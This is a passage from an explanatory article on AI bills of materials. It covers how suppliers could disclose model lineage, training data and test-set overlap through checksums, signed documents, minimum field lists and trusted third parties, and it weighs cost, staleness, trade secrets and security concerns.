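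2. It calculates a checksum for every run, about 188,000 in all, and sends these to the maker instead of the notes.
3. The maker calculates checksums for its training text in the same way and looks for matches.
4. It tells the developer which notes had many matches.

In this example, the maker would report roughly 300 notes, and the developer could remove them from its test. Matching short runs also works when a web page surrounds a note with other text. It would miss reworded notes, a weakness that Spiesberger and colleagues also found in standard cleaning methods.

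Checksums don't fully protect patients, because someone who can guess a phrase can calculate its checksum and see whether it appears. A cryptographic method called private set intersection mostly solves this problem by letting two parties find the items they have in common without showing each other the rest.

An AIBOM could make such comparisons much easier to arrange, because the developer currently often doesn't know whom to ask. The developer would learn from it that a web corpus exists, which company holds it, and which version to check.

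### Evidence for each entry

The hospital's entry was wrong even though nobody lied. An AIBOM is a set of statements by suppliers, so a reader needs a way to tell which ones to rely on.

Cisco's rules for claims that one model descends from another are a useful standard because they require official documents, checked weights or an outside analysis. Chang and colleagues used a model's name only to find relevant documents, and would have left the model unclassified if its name had been the only evidence. They also warn that a lack of documented descent doesn't show independence. Their Google and Meta comparison models had no documented descent from Qwen's weights, but might still have shared data or teacher models with Qwen.

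An AIBOM could have a field for this evidence. "Parent: Qwen2.5, named in the maker's release document" is a stronger entry than "Parent: Qwen2.5, according to the reseller". Chang and colleagues suggest that buyers could require a bill of materials and combine it with technical checks in proportion to the risk. For open-weight models, an ancestry test could show that a stated parent is implausible, but it can't prove a link under Cisco's rules. Most statements about data have no comparable check.

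The base model's maker would put a checksum of its weights in the AIBOM and digitally sign the whole document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm who wrote the document and that nobody had changed it since. If each supplier also included the checksums of its own suppliers' signed documents, a reseller couldn't remove an embarrassing upstream component from the record without being noticed.

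A signature would establish what the hospital had told the developer and when, which would matter in a contract dispute or a claim for compensation. It wouldn't make the statement true, since the hospital could validly sign its mistaken entry. Signed checksums are also little help with a hosted model, because the customer has no file to compare.

### What should the minimum be?

In 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published "SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements", a list of 48 fields for an AI system's software bill of materials (SBOM). Friedman and Leiserson value its categories but argue that it isn't really a minimum, because the document describes the elements as "not mandatory". A customer who asks for an AIBOM that follows the G7 list therefore can't be sure what it will contain. Friedman and Leiserson also consider some fields, such as "security controls", too open-ended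 for different companies to fill in consistently.

In June 2026 they proposed a smaller set as a starting point for discussion. For models, it includes a name, version, checksum, licence, supplier, original creator and lineage (the models this one was derived from). Cursor's launch-day omission would have been obvious in such a list, as either a missing or a false entry.

For datasets, their starting set includes the direct supplier and the creator. They put the original sources, lineage, and history of cleaning and filtering in a second group that needs more work before companies can record it consistently. The summariser's missing arrow belongs in that second group, so a company could fill in every basic field without revealing the overlap.

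Friedman and Leiserson propose keeping a place for these harder facts and requiring suppliers to record what they don't know as "known unknowns". If the hospital had written "some notes came from outside sources, not recorded", the developer would at least have had a reason to check. This works for gaps the supplier is aware of, but a supplier that doesn't suspect an overlap won't list it as an unknown.

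Governments and customers could phase in AI bills of materials (AIBOMs), first requiring companies to track their own components and answer questions about them, as the payment-card industry already does for software. Meanwhile, a working group of suppliers, customers and researchers would agree on the minimum fields, and a phased timetable would then require full AIBOMs. The first stage alone would do little for a developer three steps down the chain, because each company would keep its records to itself. Customers would have to rely on suppliers' assurances, backed by contract law and penalties for false claims.

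### Could disclosure help attackers?

Someone who knows which open-weight model the summariser is derived from can download that model, practise attacks on it, and then try them on the summariser. Schnurr warns that malicious actors could also exploit detailed information about a component's weaknesses.

Hiding the parent model's name gives limited protection, since an attacker can run the same ancestry tests as a developer. Secrecy is easier to justify for flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A supplier can publish the names and versions of its components and tell customers about unfixed flaws privately. Customers still need to know which components they have so they can recognise the warnings that apply to them.

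### Cost

A supplier with many customers could spend a lot of time answering their questions. If 2,000 business customers each sent a base model's maker a questionnaire that took two hours to answer, the work would take 4,000 hours, or about a year for two people. Schnurr expects that many broad requests would also delay answers to the reasonable ones. He would limit the legal duty to information that the customer needs to meet a specific obligation.

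Publishing an AIBOM once would answer many of those questions at little extra cost. It would help most if every supplier used the same fields. Friedman and Leiserson point out that without an agreed standard, vendors would have to present similar data in different ways for different customers, who would need special systems to read the data.

A small fine-tuning company has fewer people to do the work but usually less to record. The summariser's developer has two direct components and already knows most of the entries in its own column. The EU's 2026 amendments also let small companies use a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk systems. Tracing components further up the chain takes much more work. A company of ten people can't reasonably investigate a web corpus it has never seen, but it can ask its two suppliers about it and record which questions they didn't answer.

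### Stale entries

An AIBOM describes a product at one moment. If the summariser ran on a hosted model, the provider could change the model and make the entry wrong without the developer changing anything. An entry that gives only an alias, such as DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", doesn't even identify a specific release.

Schnurr recommends that suppliers announce changes without waiting for questions, because customers can't ask about an update they haven't heard of, and that customers ask for information when they have a specific need, such as investigating an incident. A dated, signed AIBOM for every release would let a developer see what had changed by comparing the new list with the old one.

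Friedman and Leiserson accept that no list can fully describe a system that searches the web or calls other tools as it works. An AIBOM for such a system could name the search tool but could not list the pages the system will later read.

### Trade secrets

Suppliers will resist publishing some facts whatever the format. Friedman and Leiserson expect data sources and lineage to be missing most often for the largest commercial models, which are also the most widely used. EU law leaves room for such omissions, because the duty to inform companies that build on a general-purpose model doesn't override trade secret protection.

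A supplier could instead disclose the facts to a third party that both sides trust. Schnurr suggests using a regulator or a private company in this way for sensitive information such as data sources. The third party would check the information and tell the customer only whether the supplier had met the requirement.

Disclosure to a third party could solve the summariser's problem better than public disclosure would. The base model's maker and the hospital could each give their data to the same third party, which would compare the two datasets and report that 300 test notes also appeared in the model's training data. The developer would learn what it needed without seeing the training data, and neither supplier would see the other's data.

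Both suppliers would have to agree to the arrangement and choose the same third party. It also has little support in current law. Article 25(4) provides for information to go only to the high-risk system's maker, although Schnurr thinks contracts could include a private third party and the AI Office's voluntary model terms could standardise this. Sending the information to a regulator instead would change whom the supplier has to inform, and he thinks that would need official guidance. Someone would also have to pay for the comparison, and the developer has little reason to do so unless it already suspects an overlap.
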